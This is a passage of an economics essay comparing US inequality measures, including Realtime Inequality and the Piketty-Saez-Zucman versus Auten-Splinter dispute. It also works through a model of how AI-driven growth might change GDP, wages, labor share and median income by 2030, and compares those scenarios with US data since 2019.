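The series can also show why a group's share changed. Equitable Growth reports that wages for the bottom 90 percent grew about half a percentage point a year faster between 2019 and 2024 than between 2000 and 2019, while wage growth for the top tenth slowed by about 0.7 points. But the top tenth's interest and dividends grew nearly 4 percent a year. Its business income grew 2.7 percent a year, while business income for households between the 50th and 90th percentiles shrank 3.8 percent a year. The top tenth's share of all personal income rose 0.4 points, although wage data alone would have suggested that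 inequality was falling.

### Realtime Inequality

Realtime Inequality is a website that publishes growth by income group every quarter. Blanchet, Saez and Zucman (2023), in *Real-Time Inequality*, explain how it works. (The *Journal of Public Economics* published a later version in 2026, with Mouillet as a fourth author.) They start from annual files based on tax returns, in which each record represents adults with a certain income, and update them in four steps:

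1. They scale each type of income to its latest national total. Corporate profits rose almost 25 percent between the second and third quarters of 2020, for example, which pushed up the top 1 percent's share because profits are concentrated.
2. They adjust how many people have jobs, using monthly survey data by race, education, sex, age and marital status.
3. They update the wage distribution with employers' records, treating the average wage in each industry in each county as if it were one worker's wage. There are about a million of these averages.
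4. They estimate who receives new government benefits from the eligibility rules.

The results come out a month after the first GDP estimate because data on corporate profits take longer. Unlike BEA's series, the results cover all of national income, including retained profits, and go up to the richest 0.01 percent.

Blanchet and colleagues tested the method on data going back to 1976. It correctly predicted whether a group's income would rise or fall 80 to 90 percent of the time, and its errors in predicted growth were limited. The 80 to 90 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because always predicting growth would be right most of the time for a group whose income usually grows. A better argument for the method is that scaling the totals alone, as in the first step, significantly underestimates inequality in recessions.

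The method assumes that the ownership of each type of capital income doesn't change in the short run. That has held in the past, since the concentration of profits has stayed stable even when profits were volatile. But if AI quickly moved profits toward companies with a few very rich owners, the website would miss part of the shift until new tax data arrived, usually at least two years later.

Blanchet, Saez and Zucman (2022) reported in conference slides that average income in every group returned to its pre-pandemic level within 20 months, whereas employment alone took ten years to recover after the 2008 financial crisis. During those 20 months, stimulus checks and unemployment benefits kept up the disposable income of the bottom half.

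### Piketty, Saez and Zucman against Auten and Splinter

The tax-based files behind Realtime Inequality come from Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose results two US government economists dispute. Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, also divide all of national income, but they find a much smaller rise at the top. The figures are the top 1 percent's share of national income:

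| | Before tax, 2019 | Rise since 1979 | After tax, 2019 | Rise since 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piketty, Saez and Zucman | 19.0% | 8.2 points | about 15% | 6.6 points |
| Auten and Splinter | 13.8% | 4.4 points | 8.8% | 1.4 points |

The two sets of estimates agree about the income on tax returns, which is 58 percent of national income. Piketty, Saez and Zucman find that the top 1 percent's share of this income rose from 7.4 percent in 1979 to 17.2 percent in 2019. The estimates differ on the other 42 percent of national income. Using the formula above, the top 1 percent must receive roughly 21 percent of it to match Piketty, Saez and Zucman's result, and 9 percent to match Auten and Splinter's.

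In their comment on Auten and Splinter's *Income Inequality in the United States*, which shares that paper's title, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) trace about three quarters of the disagreement to eight types of income. The table shows seven of them, and its last column shows how much each adds to the difference between the two estimates of the rise since 1979.

| Type of income | Share of national income, 2019 | Part going to top 1%, Piketty et al. | Part going to top 1%, Auten and Splinter | Effect on rise |
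|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnerships' untaxed profit | 2.2% | 65% | 11% | 1.1 points |
| S corporations' untaxed profit | 1.7% | 56% | 28% | 0.5 points |
| Underreported income | 4.6% | 28% | 11% | 0.2 points |
| Retirement account income | 6.7% | 10% | 6% | 0.3 points |
| Other corporations' retained profit | 3.1% | 33% | 28% | 0.4 points |
| Consumption taxes | 6.6% | 19% | 7% | 0.5 points |
| Government services (after tax only) | 15.7% | 15% | 6% | 0.8 points |

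Partnerships and S corporations are businesses whose owners pay tax on the profits through their personal returns. The largest disagreement comes from depreciation. Suppose a partnership earns 100 and buys a machine for 60 that lasts ten years. Its true profit is 94, but US tax law may let it deduct the whole 60 at once and report only 40. The other 54 belongs to the partners but doesn't appear on their tax returns.

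The strongest criticism from Piketty and colleagues is that Auten and Splinter distribute this missing profit according to the depreciation people claim on their personal returns. Only 5 percent of that depreciation comes from partnerships, so most of the profit goes to sole proprietors, such as ride-share drivers, even though partnerships accounted for all of the missing profit in 2019. When Piketty and colleagues varied their own assumptions, the top 1 percent's share stayed between 55 and 72 percent.

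Underreported income is the largest item in Auten and Splinter's comparison. They argue from tax audits that much of it belongs to people who report business losses, whereas the original Piketty, Saez and Zucman method assigned it only to people who reported profits. That method gave the top 1 percent about half of underreported business income in 2014, compared with about 15 percent in the audit data. Piketty and colleagues reply that this comparison combines cheating with legal depreciation. They add that audits rarely examine partnerships and S corporations, so they may miss evasion by the rich. On their figures, cheating explains only 5 percent of the difference between the two estimates of the rise in the top share, because Auten and Splinter's method lowers that share in both 1979 and 2019.

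Auten and Splinter found an error in how the original study treated retirement income. The study divided the investment income in retirement accounts partly according to untaxed withdrawals, most of which moved savings from one account to another. Piketty, Saez and Zucman have since revised this, though Auten and Splinter consider the fix incomplete. Auten and Splinter also assign some investment income to people whose pensions have no assets behind them, mainly government workers, which is hard to defend because such pensions earn no investment income.

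Auten and Splinter assign a company's retained profits to its owners, whom they identify mainly by dividends. This gives almost none of the profits to founders such as Jeff Bezos, whose company paid no dividends in 2019. Piketty and colleagues use estimates of share ownership, but accept that the data leave room for disagreement.

How to divide government services such as schools, police and defense among income groups is a matter of definition, because no data can show what a particular household gets from the army, for example. Auten and Splinter divide half of the cost equally among everyone, about $4,500 per person in 2019, and the rest in proportion to income. They argue that people benefit from public services partly as equals. Piketty, Saez and Zucman divide all of it in proportion to income, so it doesn't affect measured inequality.

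In a reply to earlier criticism, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Auten and Splinter said that alternative assumptions change their top shares little. But changing only how they treat partnerships and S corporations would raise their estimate of the increase in the top 1 percent's pretax share from 4.4 to about 6 percentage points. The Congressional Budget Office, which they cite, estimates that the share rose from 9 to 16 percent, though its figures include realized capital gains. A rise of 6 points or more therefore seems likelier than one of 4. The after-tax rise is less certain because it also depends on how government services are divided.

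### What the dispute means for the middle

If the top 1 percent's share of income had stayed at its 1979 level, the average income of the other 99 percent would have kept pace with national income per person. Instead, by 2019 it had fallen about 5 percent behind in Auten and Splinter's pretax figures and about 9 percent behind in Piketty, Saez and Zucman's. Spread over 40 years, the difference between the two estimates is only about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year.

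That is small compared with the gap of 1.27 points a year that Nolan, Roser and Thewissen found between US growth in GDP per capita and in median income. Neither side's estimate of the top 1 percent's share can explain most of the median's slow growth.

The dispute matters more for the bottom half. *Distributional National Accounts*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman's original paper, found that the bottom half's pretax income had stagnated at about $16,000 per adult since 1980, while the average for all adults had grown 60 percent. Auten and Splinter find that the bottom half's real income per person rose 40 percent before taxes and 66 percent after taxes and transfers between 1979 and 2019. The bottom half's share of national income is small, so assigning it slightly more raises its income a lot. If its share is 12 percent, adding 2 percentage points raises its income by a sixth.

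In Auten and Splinter's figures, the middle fifth's share of pretax income has fallen slightly since 1962, but its share after taxes and transfers has risen slightly. Even in this more optimistic account, the middle fifth kept up with the average only because of government. Some of that help comes as public services, which a family can't spend on rent. The equal division alone gives a family of four $18,000 a year in such services. Median household income leaves them out, so it can grow much more slowly than Auten and Splinter's after-tax income even if both figures are right.

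## How each measure would register AI-driven growth

Past data show how far median income can fall behind GDP per capita, but AI could change the economy much faster than anything in those data. In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published a model by Korinek and colleagues of how AI might affect US output, pay and employment by 2030. Its three scenarios are not forecasts and come without probabilities.

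### How the model works

The model divides the economy's work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract. About 62 percent of workers have cognitive jobs, meaning management, professional, sales and office work, and AI affects only their tasks. Everyone else, from cooks to electricians, does work that AI doesn't directly affect before 2030. AI then changes the economy in five steps:

1. AI takes on some cognitive tasks. It either does a task alone (automation) or helps a worker do it faster (augmentation). Both cut the cost of the task by the same percentage, but automation also moves the worker's pay for that task to the owners of capital.
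2. Lower costs raise productivity, and the economy produces more.
3. Firms need more computers and other capital. If the economy can't add capital quickly, capital becomes more expensive and its owners earn a higher return.
4. Firms need fewer cognitive workers. Cognitive wages fall only gradually, closing half of the gap to their new level each year, so firms lay some people off.
5. Laid-off workers look for jobs in other occupations, which takes time. In normal times, about one in seven unemployed people who find a job moves between cognitive work and other work. The two larger scenarios make that move harder.

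The size of the productivity gain in the second step is roughly:

productivity gain = labor share × share of tasks AI can affect × how often people use it for them × gain per task

In the middle scenario, which Korinek and colleagues call "substantial change", AI can affect 30 percent of tasks by the start of 2030, and people use it 40 percent of the time. The gain per task is 0.45 in logarithms, or about 57 percent more output from a worker or machine for the same cost. The result is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent.

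Workers and owners of capital then divide that gain. If the cost of capital didn't change, all of the gain would go to workers, and the average wage would rise about 5.5 percent. But in this scenario capital becomes 4.6 percent more expensive, so more than half of the gain goes to owners of capital, and the average wage rises about 2 percent. GDP rises much more than 3 percent because firms also add 14 percent more capital.

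### The three scenarios in 2030

In the modest scenario, AI does 4 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030, half of them alone. In the substantial scenario it does 12 percent, three quarters of them alone, and in the extreme scenario it does 30 percent, nine tenths of them alone. The table shows the results at the start of 2030. Figures are percentages above or below the no-AI path, except in the last two rows.

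| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| Average wage of people with jobs | +0.7 | +2.1 | +9.7 |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Wage in other jobs | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
| Total labor income | +0.6 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| Total capital income | +3.1 | +18.9 | +81.4 |
| Labor share (60.0% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

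AI doesn't change the size of the population in the model, so GDP per capita rises by the same percentages as GDP.

In the extreme scenario, GDP per capita is almost a third higher, but workers as a group earn practically the same as they would have without AI. People with jobs earn 9.7 percent more on average, but the share of the labor force with a job falls from 96.2 to 88.1 percent, which offsets the gain. Nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Someone looking only at the average wage would conclude that workers had received a fair part of the gains.

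GDP also overstates what the owners gain, because it includes depreciation. If capital loses 5 percent of its value a year, as the model assumes, output after depreciation is about 27 percent above the no-AI path in the extreme scenario, and owners' income after depreciation roughly doubles. AI hardware loses value much faster than that, so GDP could overstate the gain by more.

In the modest scenario, neither GDP per capita nor median income would show much. A wage gain of 0.7 percent spread over several years is too small for the Census Bureau's survey to pick up. Even in the larger scenarios, almost all the divergence comes after 2027, so the first official median to reflect much of it would be the 2028 figure, which comes out in September 2029.

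Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what they expected AI to do, and ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and the average wage 2.6 percent above it. The middle half of respondents implied GDP gains of 3 to 19 percent and wage gains of 0 to 13 percent.

The model leaves out or limits several things that could make the results worse or better. It doesn't account for layoffs reducing spending and so causing more layoffs, or for advances in robotics, which could affect the other 38 percent of workers. It also allows for very little acceleration of scientific progress, which Korinek and colleagues say probably makes their estimate of that effect too low.

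### Why the model has no median

The model has only two wages, one for cognitive jobs and one for all other jobs. In the extreme scenario, about 47 percent of the labor force have cognitive jobs by 2030, 41 percent have other jobs and 12 percent are unemployed. Ranked by pay, the person in the middle is a cognitive worker, whose wage is 11.5 percent below the no-AI path. Because this result assumes that everyone earned the same before AI, it doesn't predict the actual median.

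The effect on the median depends on where cognitive workers are in the pay distribution. Suppose five workers earn $15, $20, $25, $40 and $60 an hour, and three of them have cognitive jobs. The table applies the extreme scenario's wage changes to all five.

| Who has a cognitive job | New median | Change in median | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three best paid | $26.72 | +7% | −2% |
| The three lowest paid | $22.13 | −11.5% | +17% |
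| The workers on $20, $40 and $60 | $33.40 | +34% | 0% |

In every row, cognitive wages fall by 11.5 percent and other wages rise by 33.6 percent, but the median can rise or fall, and the mean doesn't reliably indicate which. The model's cognitive jobs include highly paid professionals, but also cashiers and office clerks, many of whom earn less than the median. If AI mainly hurt the professionals, as most people would expect and as in the first row, median pay could rise while mean pay fell.

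Pay will also change by different amounts within each group. Korinek and colleagues cite research by Autor and Thompson, which found that automating the easier tasks in a job raises the job's pay, while automating the expert tasks lowers it. In the model, a person who loses a cognitive job earns the full wage of the other group as soon as they find work there. This is unrealistic because people who found new jobs after past layoffs typically earned 10 to 20 percent less than before, with the losses concentrated among those who changed occupation. The model therefore probably overstates how well the middle of the distribution would do.

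The median household could also fare differently from the median worker. Suppose everyone lives in a couple, partners pair up at random and, as in the model, everyone earned the same before AI. In the extreme scenario, the median couple would have one partner in a cognitive job and one in another kind of job. Compared with a world without AI, that couple's income would be about 11 percent higher, while the median worker would earn 11.5 percent less. If cognitive workers lived only with other cognitive workers, the median couple would lose 11.5 percent too. Real households also have income from capital and benefits, which the model doesn't divide among people.

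The measures also depend on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, fully flexible cognitive wages would be 42 percent below the no-AI path, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If cognitive wages adjusted very slowly, they would be 2.8 percent above that path, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. The average wage of people with jobs would be 1.6 percent higher with flexible wages and 11.9 percent higher with slow adjustment, so it would be higher in the case with more unemployment. A median of the same wages could be misleading in the same way, as it was in 2020.

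### How the supply of capital decides whether wages rise

The average wage depends more than any other result on a single uncertain number, the elasticity of capital supply. Korinek and colleagues assume it is 3, meaning that the economy has 3 percent more capital when the cost of using capital is 1 percent above its no-AI level. The table shows the extreme scenario with other values of this elasticity. All columns except the last two are relative to the no-AI path.

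| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP | Average wage | Net return on capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21.3% | −9.2% | 10.3% | 41.2% |
| 3 (main estimate) | +32.4% | +9.7% | 8.3% | 45.2% |
| 6 | +37.2% | +18.3% | 7.5% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% | 6.5% | 49.1% |

GDP rises by at least a fifth in every row, but the average wage can fall by 9 percent or rise by 30 percent. When AI automates a task, all of the worker's pay for it goes to capital, even if the machine is only a little cheaper. If firms can easily buy more machines, competition passes the savings on to workers through higher pay for the tasks they still do. If machines are scarce, their owners charge more for them, which can take up more than the entire saving. The substantial scenario has the same pattern on a smaller scale, with wage effects from −1.6 to +5.6 percent.

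It isn't clear which row is most realistic. A value of three is half the long-run value in Moll and colleagues' model, but Korinek and colleagues say it is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because investors around the world finance AI computing and companies can build data centers in a year or two. But chips, electricity and construction workers could be in short supply during a boom, which would bring the outcome closer to the first row.

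The labor share falls by more than 10 points in all four rows, including the one where the average wage rises 30 percent. This fits Autor and Kausik's point that wages can rise while the labor share falls. GDP per capita is no better a guide, since it is 21 percent higher in the row where the average worker is worse off.

### What it would cost to compensate cognitive workers

In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less per job and hold 21.5 percent fewer jobs than they would without AI, so their total pay is 31 percent lower. That pay would have been about 37 percent of GDP without AI, so the loss is roughly 12 percent of no-AI GDP. The whole economy's gain is almost three times as large as that loss.

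Korinek and colleagues estimate that fully making up the loss would take about 9 percent of GDP, close to what the government spends on Social Security and Medicare together. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent better off. They say no government has ever made transfers on this scale in response to a new technology. After competition from Chinese imports destroyed jobs in some US regions, most of the compensation that was possible in theory didn't happen.

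Workers' losses could be harder to compensate in a smaller boom. In one variant, AI is as capable and widely used as in the substantial scenario, but it automates more tasks and creates no new ones, and capital is in low supply. GDP is 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, but total labor income falls by 4.3 percent of GDP. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP, which would leave little for anyone else and give the winners a strong reason to resist. Even full compensation would raise the official median only if the government paid it as cash benefits.

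### The US record since 2019

The closest real-world comparison is the recent US record, which covers the first years of generative AI. Median household income was $87,460 in 2025, which CBS News puts at only about 2.5 percent above 2019. *US household income top pre-pandemic levels for the 1st time* (ABC News, 2026) reports that 2025 was the first year median household income passed its pre-pandemic level. The gains in 2025 were also uneven, according to *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground* (Contreras, 2026).

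GDP per capita grew much more than median income. Annual growth rates from FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2025) and its 2026 update add up to about 11 percent after inflation between 2019 and 2025. The table compares the two measures by period.

| Period | GDP per capita | Median household income |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | +7.1% | −0.7% |
| 2023 to 2024 | +1.9% | +1.3% |
| 2024 to 2025 | about +1.6% | +2.6% |
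| 2019 to 2025 | about +11% | +2.5% |

(The three changes in the median compound to 3.2 percent instead of 2.5, mainly because of the Census Bureau's new population weights. The true increase is probably somewhere between the two.)

GDP per capita grew about 1.3 percentage points a year faster than the median over the six years. Nolan, Roser and Thewissen found nearly the same gap, 1.27 points, for the United States between 1979 and 2013, though they measured income a little differently. The recent gap is large but normal for the United States.

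GDP per capita figures are subject to revision. FRED showed growth of 1.8 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2025 as of May 2026, and 2.1 percent for the same period by October. USAFacts' *US Standard of Living Fact Sheet* (2026) put the level in that quarter at $70,140 in 2017 dollars. Growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 was 1.8 percent.

The labor share in the nonfarm business sector fell from 63.9 percent at the beginning of 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*) to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, a record low in a series that goes back to 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It fell again to 52.7 percent in the third quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics 2026, *Productivity and Costs*).

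A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income (the income-side version of GDP), is also at a low. It was 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. This measure is lower partly because it excludes what self-employed people earn from their own work.

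Neither number is comparable with the labor shares in the model, so a labor share of 52.7 percent doesn't mean the United States is already between the substantial and extreme scenarios.

### How much of this AI can explain

AI probably explains very little of the gap between GDP per capita and median income that has opened since 2019. The whole gap had opened by 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Between 2023 and 2025, as companies adopted generative AI and spent heavily on data centers, the median grew about as fast as GDP per capita. The pandemic and the inflation that followed are much more likely causes. ABC News blames rising prices for holding back Americans' purchasing power.

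Most of the fall in the labor share came too early to attribute to AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947*, reports that the labor share averaged 55.6 percent this decade as of the third quarter of 2025. The fall from 63.9 percent to that average accounts for about three quarters of the decline since 2000.

The model gives a rough idea of how much AI could have contributed to the fall in the labor share by mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could affect about 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people used it for about 10 percent of those, or about 1.4 percent of all tasks. If AI did 90 percent of these alone and created no new tasks for people, as in the extreme scenario, workers lost about 1.3 percent of their pay. That would lower the labor share by about 0.75 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 points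 under the modest scenario's assumptions. The model's other effects on the labor share are small at this stage and roughly cancel out. The actual labor share is 11 points lower than in 2000 and about 3 points below its average for this decade.

The 1.4 percent figure is likely too low because Korinek and colleagues give half weight to tasks where AI only assists, count rarely used tasks as zero, and rely on data from late 2025. If the true figure were three times as high, AI could have lowered the labor share by about 2 points, which is most of the drop from this decade's average but only a fifth of the drop since 2000.

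Analysts of the recent data mostly agree that AI isn't the main cause of the divergence. Gregory Daco, an economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind it came from a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. He thinks AI's main effect so far has been to concentrate gains in fewer companies. Rogelberg quotes Morgan Stanley economists who think the productivity surge could be a result of the business cycle or of habits companies developed during the pandemic. He also cites research suggesting that some companies blame AI for layoffs caused by overhiring. The labor economist Raymond Robertson attributes the falling labor share to automation in general, which is replacing workers "bit by bit". This is compatible with Daco's view, because automation includes much more than generative AI.

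Productivity data also suggest that AI's effect was still small in 2025. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that growth in total factor productivity slowed from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025. That growth should have sped up if AI were already making firms much more efficient. Instead, labor productivity grew because firms bought more equipment and software, including for AI. This spending can raise GDP and profits before it raises pay, so some of AI's effect on the labor share may come from the investment boom.

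Studies of pay don't show a clear effect yet. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labor market so far as "relatively muted". The exception they mention is starting pay in exposed occupations, where they call the evidence mixed, citing Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) and Azar and colleagues (2025). Starting pay is a sensible place to look because employers can offer new hires less without cutting anyone's wage. But new hires are a small part of the workforce, so even a drop in their pay would barely change the median.

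The strongest evidence that AI has begun to matter comes from 2026. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, nonfarm business productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, and profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations were 18.7 percent higher than a year earlier. The labor share fell about one point in a year, compared with an average of 0.4 points a year since 2000. The substantial scenario has it falling at roughly the same average pace, four points in four years.

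I would be cautious about these figures, though.

The first estimate of third-quarter productivity growth was 3.6 percent. The labor share for the first quarter of 2026 was first estimated at 54.1 percent and then revised to 53.7 percent. Revisions like these could account for part of the one-year fall.

Prices also account for some of the fall in the labor share. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, average hourly pay rose 4.2 percent before inflation and 0.7 percent after it, while productivity rose 2.4 percent. The labor cost of each unit of output therefore rose 1.8 percent, and the labor share fell only because firms' selling prices rose faster than that. Roytburg mentions oil-driven inflation in the spring and summer, and higher oil prices can raise profits relative to pay without any change in technology.

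Korinek and colleagues say the muted effects so far fit both a future in which AI stays a modest technology and one in which a much larger change has barely begun. GDP per capita, median income and the labor share can't yet be used to distinguish these futures, because the paper's three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026. Pay and unemployment by occupation would be more informative. In the substantial scenario, by 2030 wages in other jobs have risen about 6 percent relative to those in cognitive jobs, and unemployment among cognitive workers has risen from 2.9 to 4.5 percent. A recession or an oil shock could also lower the labor share, but it probably wouldn't raise electricians' pay while office workers lost their jobs.
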